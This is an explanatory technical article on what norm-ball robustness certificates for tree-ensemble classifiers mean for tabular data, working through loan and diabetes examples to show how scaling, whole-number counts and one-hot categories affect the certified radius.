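# What norm-ball robustness certificates mean for tabular and categorical features

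## What does a robustness certificate promise about one row of a table?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same decision for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. They began to look for proofs that no such change exists around a particular picture. Others asked the same question about models that classify the rows of a table, such as loan applications, medical records or logs of network traffic. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) gave an exact method for tree ensembles, the most common kind of model for such data.

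Every number in a picture is the brightness of a pixel, measured on the same scale, and making a pixel slightly brighter doesn't change what the picture shows. The numbers in a table stand for different things, such as incomes, ages, counts and categories. Some can take only a few values, and others are calculated from other columns. A robustness proof about "every input within a stated distance" is just as correct for a table as for a picture, but it is harder to work out which real events it covers.

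### Rows, features and trees

Each row of a table describes one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column holds one feature. A numerical feature, such as income, can take any value in a range. A count, such as the number of late payments, must be a whole number. A yes/no feature is either 1 or 0. A categorical feature, such as occupation, takes one value from a fixed list, often with no natural order, so most models can use it only after software converts it to numbers. A derived feature is calculated from other features by a formula. For example, a debt-to-income ratio is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) add that certain features, such as blood group or date of birth, cannot be changed, and that many others have fixed limits. Age, for example,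 is a whole number between 0 and 120.

The proofs discussed here mostly concern decision trees and combinations of them. Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the row left or right, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a number. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) points out that yes/no features fit the same scheme with a threshold of 0.5. A tree ensemble sums or averages the outputs of many trees. The usual kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees; XGBoost is a widely used program for training boosted trees.

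Neural networks have not displaced these models on tabular data. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes them as routine in many applications, especially in finance. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) attributes their wide use in finance and health care to the small data sets common in those fields and to the demand for models that people can interpret and train with few resources.

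### Distance, attacks and proofs

Most work on certifying tree ensembles uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference between two rows in any single feature. If two applicants differ only by 0.02 in scaled income and 0.05 in debt ratio, their L-infinity distance is 0.05. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around a row contains all rows within distance ε of it. This ball is shaped like a box, because all features can change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. Because columns come in different units, researchers usually rescale them first, often to run from 0 to 1, and ε is measured in the scaled units.

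Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, define the minimal radius r* as the size of the smallest change that gives the row a different class:

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the row, f is the classifier, δ lists the change in each feature, and r* is the size, measured in the chosen norm, of the smallest δ that changes the class f assigns. A certificate at radius ε proves that f assigns the same class to x and to every row within distance ε of it. Such a proof exists whenever ε is smaller than r*, although a verifier may fail to find it.

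The proof covers only one row, so a certificate for one applicant does not carry over to the next. Naik and colleagues, in their paper on sensitivity, contrast this local robustness with the question of whether any two rows in the whole input space differ only in certain features, such as race or gender, yet get clearly different outputs. A certificate for one row does not answer that question.

Researchers summarize a model's robustness by its certified accuracy, the share of test rows that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof at radius ε succeeds. The correctness requirement matters because a classifier that puts every row in the same class is perfectly stable but useless, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) note in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. Certified accuracy can be close to ordinary accuracy or far below it. Gerlach and colleagues checked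 random forests with an exact solver and found 73% accuracy and 70% certified accuracy on a data set of German credit applicants, but 77% and 10% on a data set of payment fraud. They used a different radius for each data set.

An attack searches for a nearby row that the model classifies differently. If it finds one, the distance to that row is an upper limit on r*. A failed search is only weak evidence that no such row exists, because a better search might have found one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that XGBoost models were barely susceptible to ZOO, an attack that estimates the model's slope from small steps, but highly susceptible to Square Attack, which makes random jumps. A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so small steps usually reveal no slope, while a larger jump may cross a threshold.

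The smallest change an attack finds that alters the class can be much larger than the true minimum. Chen and colleagues ran an attack, an exact solver and their own fast verifier on the same models. On a diabetes data set with 8 features, the attack's changes averaged 0.064, the exact minimum averaged 0.049, and the fast verifier guaranteed 0.042. On a data set of spam web pages, the attack's average was 0.027 and the exact average was 0.00076, so treating the attack's result as a safety margin would overstate the margin by a factor of about 35.

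In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a study of network intrusion detectors, Zaro (2026) separates attack results from proofs. Zaro describes the lowest detection rate under attack as "the worst case over the attacks we ran, not a certified bound". Zaro then used an exact solver on the tree ensembles to classify each row as certified, evaded or undecided. At the largest budget, the random forest's certified detection rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%. The rate is a range because the solver ran out of time on some rows and, on others, returned a solution that did not fool the real model.

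### The proof for a single tree

The exact r* is easy to compute for one tree. Chen and colleagues start by observing that each leaf corresponds to a box, the set of all rows that satisfy every comparison on the path to that leaf. In an example from Devos and colleagues, one leaf's box contains everyone whose age is below 50 and whose height is at least 200. To find these boxes, the procedure starts at the root with a box that contains every possible row, and each comparison on the way down cuts that box along one feature. The leaf boxes fill the input space without overlapping.

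The next step is to compute how far the row would have to move to enter each box. For each feature, the required change is zero if the row's value lies in the box's interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearest end of the interval. The L-infinity distance to the box is the largest of these changes. The smallest distance to a box whose leaf has a different class from the row's is r*.

A small decision tree for loan applications refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 0.35. It approves everyone else if their scaled income is above 0.225 and refuses them otherwise. These rules divide the possible inputs into three boxes, two for refusal and one for approval. An applicant with scaled income 0.30 and ratio 0.30 is in the approval box. This applicant would enter one refusal box if the ratio rose by just over 0.05, and the other if scaled income fell by 0.075. The distance to the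 nearer box is r* = 0.05.

The tree refuses an applicant with scaled income 0.20 and ratio 0.40. Approval requires income to rise by 0.025 and the ratio to fall by 0.05. The distance is again 0.05, because the L-infinity distance counts only the larger change.

The running time grows with the number of leaves times the number of features, and Chen and colleagues reduce it further by updating the distance during the descent, so that each node takes constant time. Every radius below r* has a certificate, and for any radius above r* the nearest box with a different class contains a counterexample.

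An ensemble is harder to certify than a single tree because its decision depends on the leaves that a row reaches in all the trees at once. A combination of leaves matters only if their boxes share a point inside the ball, and K trees of n leaves each can have as many as n^K combinations. Calzavara and colleagues give an example of three trees that decide by majority on a feature with the value 11, which an attacker can move by up to 2. The trees have thresholds at 10, 12 and 17. Lowering the value can fool the tree with threshold 10, and raising it can fool the tree with threshold 12, but no single value fools both, so the majority holds. A verifier that checked each tree separately and combined their worst leaves would count two failures and wrongly withhold a certificate. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance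 in a time that stays manageable as the ensemble grows.

In practice, one can either wait for an exact answer or accept a guaranteed radius that may be smaller than r*. Chen and colleagues tested an exact solver on an ensemble of 300 trees for HIGGS, a physics data set with 28 features, and it took 68 minutes per row. Their own method, which examines combinations within small groups of trees and bounds the rest, took 1.29 seconds per row. It guaranteed an average radius of 0.0022, while the exact average was 0.0028.

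Sums of one-split trees are an exception for some distances. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, show that exact proofs for these models are fast under the L-infinity distance and the L0 distance, which counts how many features differ. Under distances in between, such as ordinary straight-line distance, the problem is NP-complete again, because a change in one feature uses up part of the allowance for the others, which doesn't happen in an L-infinity ball. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *CERBO*, a paper on credit and bail models, illustrate a shared allowance with a simple case of two one-split trees and a budget large enough to cross either threshold but not both.

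### A loan model and two applicants

Suppose a lender's model consists of three one-split trees, each of which outputs +1 or −1. The first outputs +1 if income is above $45,000, the second if the column "owns home" is above 0.5, and the third if the debt-to-income ratio is at most 0.35. The model approves the loan if the outputs sum to a positive number. The lender divides income by $200,000 before it enters the model, so the income threshold becomes 0.225. The other two inputs already run from 0 to 1. The table also records monthly debt, but no tree uses that column.

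Applicant A rents, earns $60,000 a year ($5,000 a month), and pays $1,500 a month on debts, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. The trees give +1, −1 and +1, so the model approves the application. Applicant B also rents and has the same income but pays $2,000 a month on debts, which gives a ratio of 0.40. The trees give +1, −1 and −1, so the model rejects the application.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) give the proof for models of this kind in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Each feature can change independently within an L-infinity ball, so the lowest total anywhere in the ball is the sum of each feature's lowest contribution, and likewise for the highest. The trees can therefore be grouped by the feature they split on and each feature treated separately, checking only the thresholds within ε of the row's value.

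| Input | Gives +1 when | A: range at ε = 0.05 | A: output | B: range at ε = 0.04 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ÷ $200,000 | above 0.225 | 0.25 to 0.35 | +1 | 0.26 to 0.34 | +1 |
| Owns home | above 0.5 | 0 to 0.05 | −1 | 0 to 0.04 | −1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | at most 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.35 | +1 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −1 |
| Sum | above 0: approve | | +1 | | −1 |

No tree changes its output anywhere in either ball. A's ratio can reach at most 0.35, so the sum stays at +1 and the model approves every row within 0.05 of A. B's ratio cannot fall below 0.36, so the sum stays at −1 and the model refuses every row within 0.04 of B.

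For A, any ratio above 0.35 brings the sum down to −1, so no radius larger than 0.05 has a certificate. For B, a ratio of exactly 0.35 already leads to approval, so the proof succeeds only for radii below 0.05. As long as the applicant rents, the three trees make the same decisions as the small tree in the previous section, and the box procedure gives the same 0.05.

Andriushchenko and Hein say they concentrate on continuous features, and home ownership is not continuous. The calculation still works, but A's certificate covers rows in which the home column equals 0.03, a value that no applicant can have.

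### When does a certificate protect the applicant?

A proof about a ball is useful to the extent that the ball matches the changes that can happen to a row. Calzavara and colleagues describe an attacker as a rule that maps each row to the set of rows it could be turned into, and they count a classifier as stable if it gives every row in that set the original class. The same description fits a clerk who mistypes a figure or an applicant whose circumstances change. A row is feasible if it could occur in reality, with valid categories, whole-number counts and consistent derived fields. The realistic change set of a row is the set of all feasible rows that a given person, attacker or source of error could produce from it.

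If the ball contains the whole set of realistic changes to a row, the certificate proves that none of them can alter the model's decision. The certificate does not cover realistic rows outside the ball. The model may still make the same decision on those rows, but showing this requires further evidence.

A certificate doesn't cover realistic changes that fall outside the ball. Suppose applicant A takes out a car loan that costs $400 a month. A's monthly debt rises to $1,900, and the ratio rises by 0.08 to 0.38. The model rejects the new row. A's certificate is still correct, because it covered only changes in the ratio of at most 0.05.

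The opposite mismatch can also occur, when the ball contains impossible rows. For example, suppose a model refuses anyone with more than 2.5 late payments, an applicant has 2, and the ball lets that count move by 0.6. The proof fails because the ball includes 2.6. This failure is a false alarm because the only counterexamples are impossible rows. Nobody can have 2.6 late payments, and 3 lies outside the ball.

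A larger radius covers more of the realistic changes, but it also tends to include more impossible rows, any one of which can make the proof fail. Certified accuracy doesn't show whether the ball misses realistic changes or includes impossible rows, because its calculation uses only the model, the test rows and the ball.

Even if the ball contained exactly the realistic changes to a row, the correct decision might not be the same for all of them. Slightly altering the pixels in a picture usually doesn't change what it shows, so a model that stops labeling a cat as a cat has made a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed for tables. In their example, an applicant's employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field differs, but the applicant is now a higher risk and a refusal would probably be right.

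Applicant B's certificate raises the same difficulty for the person refused. It guarantees that no change of up to 0.04 in each input brings approval, which may reassure a lender who worries about slightly false figures. But it also means that paying $200 less a month on debts, which lowers the ratio to 0.36, would still leave B refused. At B's present income, the reduction has to be at least $250. Hossain and colleagues train models toward the opposite guarantee, a proof for a requested share of rejected people that some feasible change would reverse the decision. If the lender retrained the model to give B a larger certified radius, it would be harder for B to get approved through honest repayment as well as through false figures.

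## How large is the ball in years, dollars and test results?

A radius of 0.05 has no unit. Its size in dollars or years depends on how each column was scaled before testing, so readers have to convert the radius back to each column's original units to see which real changes a certificate covers.

### Scaling sets an exchange rate

Researchers usually scale columns in one of two ways. Min-max scaling subtracts the column's smallest value from each entry and divides by the column's range, so that the entries run from 0 to 1. Standardization subtracts the column's average and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how far entries typically lie from the average. To get back to raw units, one multiplies the radius by the number that the scaling divided by:

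min-max scaling: raw change = ε × (largest value − smallest value)

standardization: raw change = ε × standard deviation

An L-infinity ball has the same ε in every column, so these divisors determine how large a change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another. The lender in the loan example divides income by $200,000 and leaves the debt-to-income ratio as it is. A radius of 0.05 therefore allows a change of $10,000 in income and of 5 percentage points in the ratio, and the two changes are equally large under this distance. The choice of divisor makes $2,000 of income equivalent to one percentage point of the ratio, without anyone at the lender having to decide that it should be.

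### The same decisions with a different radius

A tree makes the same decisions after any rescaling that keeps a column's values in order, as long as its thresholds are rescaled too. "Income above $45,000" and "scaled income above 0.225" pick out the same people, and so would a comparison of logarithms. But rescaling changes the certified radius, because the radius depends on how far a value lies from a threshold.

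Suppose one person with an income of $2,000,000 applies, and the lender now divides all incomes by $2,000,000 so that they still run from 0 to 1. Applicant A's $60,000 becomes 0.03, and the $45,000 threshold becomes 0.0225. The model approves and refuses the same people as before, and A still earns $15,000 more than the threshold. But that gap is now 0.0075 after scaling, so A can be certified only for radii below 0.0075, down from 0.05.

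Applicant A's old certificate covered changes of up to $10,000 in income and 5 percentage points in the debt ratio. The new one covers almost $15,000 in income but less than 0.75 points in the ratio, so neither certificate covers everything the other does. Applicant B's refusal depends on the ratio, which the lender did not rescale, so B's radius stays just under 0.05. B's radius used to be practically the same as A's and is now almost seven times as large, although neither applicant's circumstances have changed.

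Standardization reduces the effect of an extreme value but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 applicants have an average income of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, adding the $2,000,000 income raises the standard deviation to about $68,000. A radius of 0.3 then grows from $9,000 to about $20,500. The radius also depends on which rows set the scale. A Caltech page of benchmark data sets advises users to split the data into training and test rows before scaling. If the lender follows this advice and takes the range from the training rows, A's radius depends on whether a random split puts the richest applicant in the training rows or the test rows.

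A distance that ignores units avoids the problem. Naik and colleagues count the thresholds in the ensemble that one row lies below and the other does not. Moving from $60,000 to $40,000 crosses one threshold in the lender's model, whether the column holds dollars, fractions or logarithms. But this distance depends on the model. In an ensemble with fifty income thresholds between those two amounts, the same change would be a distance of fifty. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) also certifies regression and classification models in a distance defined by the trees, and it warns against confusing the results with robustness to arbitrary changes in the raw input.

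### Two medical benchmarks in raw units

Chen and colleagues scaled all their data to run from 0 to 1 so that changes on different data sets would be "comparable". Two of these data sets are medical and have easily interpreted columns. The breast-cancer data describe tissue samples. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) lists nine features, such as clump thickness and uniformity of cell size, each graded in whole numbers from 1 to 10. The diabetes data describe 768 women of Pima heritage aged 21 or over. SCI2S's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, a page from a research group at the University of Granada, gives each column's lowest and highest values.

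For both data sets, Chen and colleagues computed the average exact r* of an ordinary boosted-tree model and of a robustly trained one, whose training accounted for the worst change within a chosen radius. The table shows these averages multiplied by the column ranges.

| Column | Range in the data | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer: average r*** | | **0.210** | **0.400** |
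| Each of nine grades | 1 to 10 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| **Diabetes: average r*** | | **0.049** | **0.112** |
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Glucose after two hours | 0 to 199 | 9.8 | 22.3 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 0 to 122 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| Skin fold (mm) | 0 to 99 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Insulin (mu U/ml) | 0 to 846 | 41 | 95 |
| Body mass index | 0 to 67.1 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Diabetes pedigree score | 0.078 to 2.42 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
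| Age (years) | 21 to 81 | 2.9 | 6.7 |

These are averages, and an individual patient's r* can be much smaller. If a tissue sample's r* equals the ordinary model's average, all nine grades can move at once by up to 1.9 each, which means one grade up or down because grades are whole numbers. The ball around a sample with middling grades then contains 3^9, or 19,683, valid combinations. At the robustly trained model's average, each grade can move by up to three, and the ball contains 7^9 combinations, about 40 million.

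The same arithmetic gives a much weaker result for pregnancies. At a radius of 0.049, the count can change by at most 0.8, so the ball contains no woman with a different number of pregnancies. It does contain women almost three years older or younger, with blood pressure 6 mm Hg higher or lower. With robust training, the average radius is large enough to include a difference of one pregnancy.

The common scale makes the radii comparable only as fractions of each column's range. The average r* of 0.210 on breast cancer is about 276 times the average of 0.00076 on the spam web pages, but part of that gap may arise because the breast cancer columns hold coarse grades. Neighboring grades are 0.111 apart after scaling, so a threshold halfway between them is 0.056 from the nearest possible sample. In a column of continuous measurements, a row can be arbitrarily close to a threshold.

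### Serial numbers and false zeros

LIBSVM, a software library whose website distributes many standard benchmark files, lists 683 rows and 10 features for the breast-cancer file. mldata's *breast-cancer* (2010), an archived copy of that file, states that column 1 of the original data contains the sample ID, and its first rows show long code numbers before the grades. The UCI repository marks the sample code as an identifier and does not count it as a feature. The Caltech page offers the same 683 rows with the ID removed, leaving nine features.

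Chen and colleagues took their data from LIBSVM and list ten features for breast cancer, so their models could split on the sample code. A ball of radius 0.210 lets that code change by up to about a fifth of its range, along with the grades. If any tree splits on the code, r* partly measures how far a serial number lies from a threshold; otherwise, the code doesn't affect the certificate.

The diabetes columns have a different flaw. mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the documentation for a package of benchmark data, notes that the original data contain physically impossible values, such as a blood pressure or body mass index of 0. Its corrected version treats zeros as missing in glucose, blood pressure, skin fold, insulin and body mass index, but not in pregnancies, where zero is a real count.

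These zeros widen five of the eight ranges in the table, so a given ε covers a larger raw change in those columns. If the lowest real body mass index were 18, the column's range would shrink from 67 to about 49, and a radius of 0.049 would cover 2.4 points instead of 3.3. The zeros are also a real type of error in such records. If a clinic does not measure a woman whose body mass index is 30 and someone enters 0, the scaled value drops by 0.45, which is nine times the ordinary model's average r* and four times the robustly trained model's.

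Copies of the data also differ in scale. Features in mldata's *diabetes_scale* run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance relative to Chen and colleagues' scale. A radius of 0.049 on their scale would be 0.098 in that file, for the same model and patients.

### Whole numbers and natural limits

A verifier can use a different width for each column. Chen and colleagues point out that their method works for any box, with a separate interval for each feature. They suggest, for example, letting one feature take any value while holding the others fixed, to prove that this feature alone cannot change the decision. Separate intervals also let a user exclude many impossible rows from the ball.

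For a count, one converts the radius to raw units, cuts the interval at the column's natural limits, and rounds the ends inward to whole numbers. For a woman with one pregnancy and a radius of 0.112, the raw interval runs from −0.9 to 2.9. Cutting it at zero gives 0 to 2.9, and rounding gives 0 to 2. The smaller interval contains every possible count in the original, so the proof covers the same real women and is less likely to fail because of an impossible count.

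Fractions can still cause false alarms inside the rounded interval. Suppose one tree tests whether the number of pregnancies is at most 1.3 and another tests whether it is at most 1.6. A value of 1.5 fails the first test and passes the second, which no whole number can do. For whole numbers, both tests mean "at most 1", so replacing both thresholds with 1 before running the verifier ensures that every region between thresholds contains a possible count.

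Published results may show the effect of fractional grades. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) tests models on breast cancer data at a radius of 0.05. With grades from 1 to 10 scaled to run from 0 to 1, this radius is 0.45 of a grade, so no other combination of valid grades lies within it. One single-tree model in the paper has an accuracy of 94.8% but a robustness of only 90.4%. On the graded data, such a gap can come only from fractional grades or, if the model uses it, from the sample code.

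Cutting the interval at a limit usually matters less for trees than rounding does. After the lender changes the income divisor to $2,000,000, a ball of radius 0.04 around applicant B covers incomes from −$20,000 to $140,000. The negative incomes are impossible, but the model gives them the same output as an income of zero because it has no threshold below zero. A value beyond the limit reaches the same leaf as the limit unless a threshold lies between them. A neural network's output is not guaranteed to stay constant beyond the limit, so an impossible value can produce an output that no valid row would.

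One should cut the interval only at limits that hold in reality. The grades cannot go below 1 or above 10. In the diabetes data, the minimum age is 21 because the people who assembled the data chose adult women, but 81 is only the age of the oldest patient. Cutting the scaled interval at 1 would exclude an 83-year-old woman, who could be a patient. A tree with no threshold above 81 would give her the same decision as an 81-year-old with the same test results, though the data include no patient over 81 to justify treating the two alike.

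### One data set, many radii

Researchers have not settled on a radius for these benchmarks. For diabetes, *Beyond Robustness* uses 0.01, while *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses 0.1 for all its data sets. Chen and colleagues trained their robust model with 0.2. On columns that run from 0 to 1, these radii correspond to about 7 months, 6 years and 12 years of age, and to 1.2, 12 and 24 mm Hg of blood pressure. Training with the largest radius favors the same decision for women who differ by 12 years, 40 points of glucose and 13 points of body mass index at once, many of whom would have different risks of diabetes.

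Training with the large radius did not reduce this model's accuracy, which was 78.6% on test rows, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model. But its average r* was only 0.112, so training with a given radius does not guarantee that the finished model is robust at that radius. Training radii can also vary widely on the same data. On a data set of RNA sequences, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) used a radius of 0.03 for its own method and 0.20 for that of Chen and colleagues. Accuracy was 91.1% and 87.3% respectively, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training.

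Papers also use the name "breast-cancer" for different datasets, so you can't tell from the name alone which data a radius refers to. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* uses it for a set of 569 rows with 30 features, so its radius of 0.1 does not convert to 0.9 of a grade.

The conversion is different when all features share one allowance. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) certify breast cancer at a radius of 1.0 under the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all features. Each step of one grade uses 1/9 of this allowance, so the ball contains every sample at most nine steps away in total. One grade could go from 1 to 10, or all nine could move by one. They also certify at 0.7 under straight-line (L2) distance, which allows a single grade to move by 6.3 or all nine to move by 2.1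 each. On diabetes they use 0.05 for both distances. Making a woman three years older uses the whole allowance, so nothing else about her may differ.

Recent work still uses these benchmarks, but there is no agreed radius. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reuses a model that Chen and colleagues published. Zaro certifies network intrusion detectors at radii including 0.2. Gerlach and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier work chose the radius arbitrarily for each data set.

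### Grounds for choosing a radius

Gerlach and colleagues train an ordinary random forest and, instead of choosing a radius arbitrarily, look for the one at which the forest's certified accuracy falls about 10% below its ordinary accuracy. This gives 0.06 for German credit, 0.0033 for Adult (US census records with income as the target), and 0.000152 for payment fraud. The procedure makes training methods easier to compare because the test is neither too easy nor too hard. But the radius depends on the model's weaknesses, not on changes that happen to people. If age is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0033 would cover a one-year change only if the ages spanned about 303 years.

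The radius also depends on the forest. On the fraud data, the random forest in Gerlach and colleagues' later comparison lost 87% of its accuracy at a radius chosen to produce a 10% loss.

Another way to check the radius is to look at the training labels near each test row. Chandra and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' verifier on 2,200 test rows from a benchmark with 22 features and found 258 rows where the decision could change within the ball. For 35 of these, the ball contained training rows of both classes, so a change of decision might be correct. For 137, the nearby training rows all had the same class, and for the other 86 there were too few nearby training rows to tell. This check can show that a radius is too large for some rows, but not that it is large enough to cover the changes that matter.

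Choosing a radius can also mean judging who deserves equal treatment. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, call a model fair to a person if it gives the same decision to everyone similar to that person. They standardize the numerical columns and set ε = 0.3. In the Adult data, similar people can then differ in age by up to 3.95 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 years. A random forest passed this test for 85.4% of people. Ranzato et al.'s own tree passed for 95.2% but was about two percentage points less accurate.

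Stating the radius in years makes it easier for a reader to dispute. The radius is 3.95 years rather than, say, five because Ranzato and colleagues chose 0.3 and converted it afterward. They also try a radius that depends on age, with 2.63 years for people up to 37 and 5.26 years for older people. Conversion can also expose mistakes. For the German credit data, they equate radii of 0.2 and 0.4 with 0.24 and 0.47 years. These two figures are probably wrong, because they imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 years, which is implausibly narrow for borrowers with a median age of 33.

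Measurement error is a better reason than any of these to certify an interval. If a cuff shows a blood pressure of 78 when the true value is 74, the patient's health is the same, so the correct decision has not changed. Errors can affect several measurements at once, and errors from separate instruments are often unrelated, so a box suits them. A laboratory can also state its errors in raw units, so the interval's width doesn't have to be based on the range of the data.

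Suppose a clinic has tested its cuffs and found that every reading falls within 6 mm Hg of the true pressure. Dividing 6 by the diabetes column's range of 122 gives 0.049, about the same as the ordinary model's average r*. For a patient whose certificate covers an error of this size, the model would have made the same decision with the true pressure. Two readings of the same pressure could differ by 12 mm Hg, if one is 6 too high and the other 6 too low, so guaranteeing that a repeat measurement won't change the decision requires a radius of 0.098.

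Measuring instruments seldom have a strict maximum error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side contains 95% of them. With five measured columns and independent errors, all five fall inside their intervals only about 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). To include all five in 95% of cases, each interval has to extend 2.57 standard deviations on either side. The certificate is still a proof about every row in the box, but the patient's true values lie in that box only with a certain probability.

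Some errors grow with the size of the measurement. An insulin test that is accurate to within 10% could be off by 8 units at a reading of 80 and by 80 units at a reading of 800. A ball of radius 0.049 allows 41 units at both readings, which is about five times the test's possible error at 80 but only about half of it at 800. Taking logarithms of the readings first turns a fixed percentage into a fixed distance, and a tree makes the same decisions as before if its thresholds are converted in the same way.

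A single radius has to be large enough for the worst column. The ball covers all the expected errors if

ε ≥ the largest value of (error in a column ÷ that column's divisor).

Suppose the clinic expects errors of up to 6 mm Hg in blood pressure, one year in age and one in the number of pregnancies. Divided by the column ranges, these are 0.049, 0.017 and 0.059. The radius must be 0.059 to cover the error in pregnancies, but that also lets age move by 3.5 years and body mass index by almost 4 points. The proof may then fail because of a change in age larger than the clinic expects.

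The clinic can avoid this by dividing each column by its own expected error. A radius of 1 then allows each measurement to be off by at most the amount the clinic considers possible, while a column without error, such as a verified date of birth, stays fixed. The instruments' errors now determine how changes in different columns compare, and Chen and colleagues' method can check the resulting box directly.

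## What does the ball do to categories and yes/no fields?

Applicant B's refusal has a certificate at ε = 0.04, but B could get the loan by giving one false answer on the form. B rents, and claiming to own a home would change the "owns home" column from 0 to 1 and the second tree's output from −1 to +1. The three trees would then output +1, +1 and −1, and the model would approve the loan. The certificate doesn't cover the false answer because it moves the input a distance of 1, which is 25 times the certified radius.

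An error about home ownership, deliberate or not, replaces one answer with another, whereas a blood pressure reading can be off by a small amount. Whether a ball contains the other answer depends on how the software turned the answers into numbers.

### One-hot columns

One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with one 0/1 column for each possible value and sets exactly one of these columns to 1. If the lender's form offered three answers about housing (rents, owns, lives with family), a renter would be (1, 0, 0) and an owner (0, 1, 0). Going from one to the other changes two columns by 1 each, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the L1 distance is 2, and the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Every pair of categories is equally far apart, however similar they are in meaning.

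A yes/no field needs only one column, so its two answers are at distance 1 under all three measures. Under L1, a false answer about housing therefore uses twice as much of the allowance if the form offers three answers instead of two. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) also counts both columns that change when a category changes.

A tree usually splits a 0/1 column at 0.5, so it treats 0.6 exactly like 1. Its output can therefore change well before the column has moved by a full 1. The table compares the distance to a real row with the radius at which such trees are first affected.

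| One-hot feature | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from one category to another | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Smallest radius at which a row can count as having no category | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Radius above which a row can count as having a different category | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

When the radius is below 0.5, no 0/1 column can cross the 0.5 threshold between its two values. The proof then covers only people whose categories match the applicant's.

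An L-infinity ball with a radius just above 0.5 lets every 0/1 column round to 0 or 1 independently. A one-hot feature with k categories has 2^k patterns of zeros and ones, of which only k are valid. The three housing columns, for example, have eight patterns. Three are real answers, one selects no answer, and the other four combine two or three answers.

If a proof succeeds at a radius of 0.6, the trees' decision is the same for every category. The ball contains no valid row with a different category, but it does contain (0.4, 0.6, 0), which the trees treat as an owner. The same radius also lets income change by $120,000 and the debt ratio by 60 percentage points, so the proof will seldom succeed.

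The lender can avoid this by setting a separate interval for each column, which Chen and colleagues' method accepts. The home column can run from 0 to 1 while the other columns stay within 0.04 of the applicant's values. For applicant B, the verifier then finds that a false answer would lead to approval. For applicant A, owning a home only raises the sum from +1 to +3, so the proof succeeds. An interval from 0 to 1 works well for a yes/no field because both ends are valid answers.

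### Two categories or none

Separate intervals are not enough for a feature with several one-hot columns, because they can allow combinations that no real row has. Ranzato and colleagues give an example with two trees and a color feature stored in a "white" and a "black" column. Both trees give a white person the same label. But if each column can range from 0 to 1, the box also includes the impossible row (0, 0), where the trees give different labels.

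Ranzato and colleagues attribute the failed proof to this impossible row. In their example the proof should fail anyway, because both trees give a black person the other label. A slightly different model does produce a false alarm. It gives one point if the white column is 1 and one point if the black column is 1, and it approves everyone with at least one point. The model approves every real person, but the proof fails because the impossible row (0, 0) gets no points.

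The repair adds two rules to the verifier: each column must be exactly 0 or 1, and the columns of one feature must sum to 1, so only valid categories remain. Trees need both rules. If the columns only had to be nonnegative and sum to 1, the housing answer could be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). No column exceeds 0.5, so the trees would treat this row as having no housing answer.

Someone has to tell the software which columns are categories, because it can't determine this from the numbers alone. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested attacks on a boosted-tree model, with two fields declared categorical and one declared a whole number. Attack methods that ignored the structure of tabular data produced rows farther from the originals.

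### Fractional categories in neural networks

A tree that splits the home column at 0.5 gives the same output for 0.04 as for 0. A neural network's output generally shifts with any change in its inputs, so impossible category values can cause false alarms at a very small radius. In the simplest case, the model is a single weighted sum. Suppose owning a home adds 2 points to a score, the lender approves anyone who scores above zero, and a renter scores −0.05. At ε = 0.04, the home column can add 0.08 points, which raises the score to 0.03. The proof of refusal then fails because of a home value of 0.04, which no real applicant can have.

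The effect grows with the number of categories. Suppose a field has 100 one-hot columns, half with a weight of +1 and half with −1. A real change of category moves the score by at most 2 points. A ball of radius 0.04 contains no real change of category, but it lets all 100 columns move in the worst direction at once, which moves the score by 4 points.

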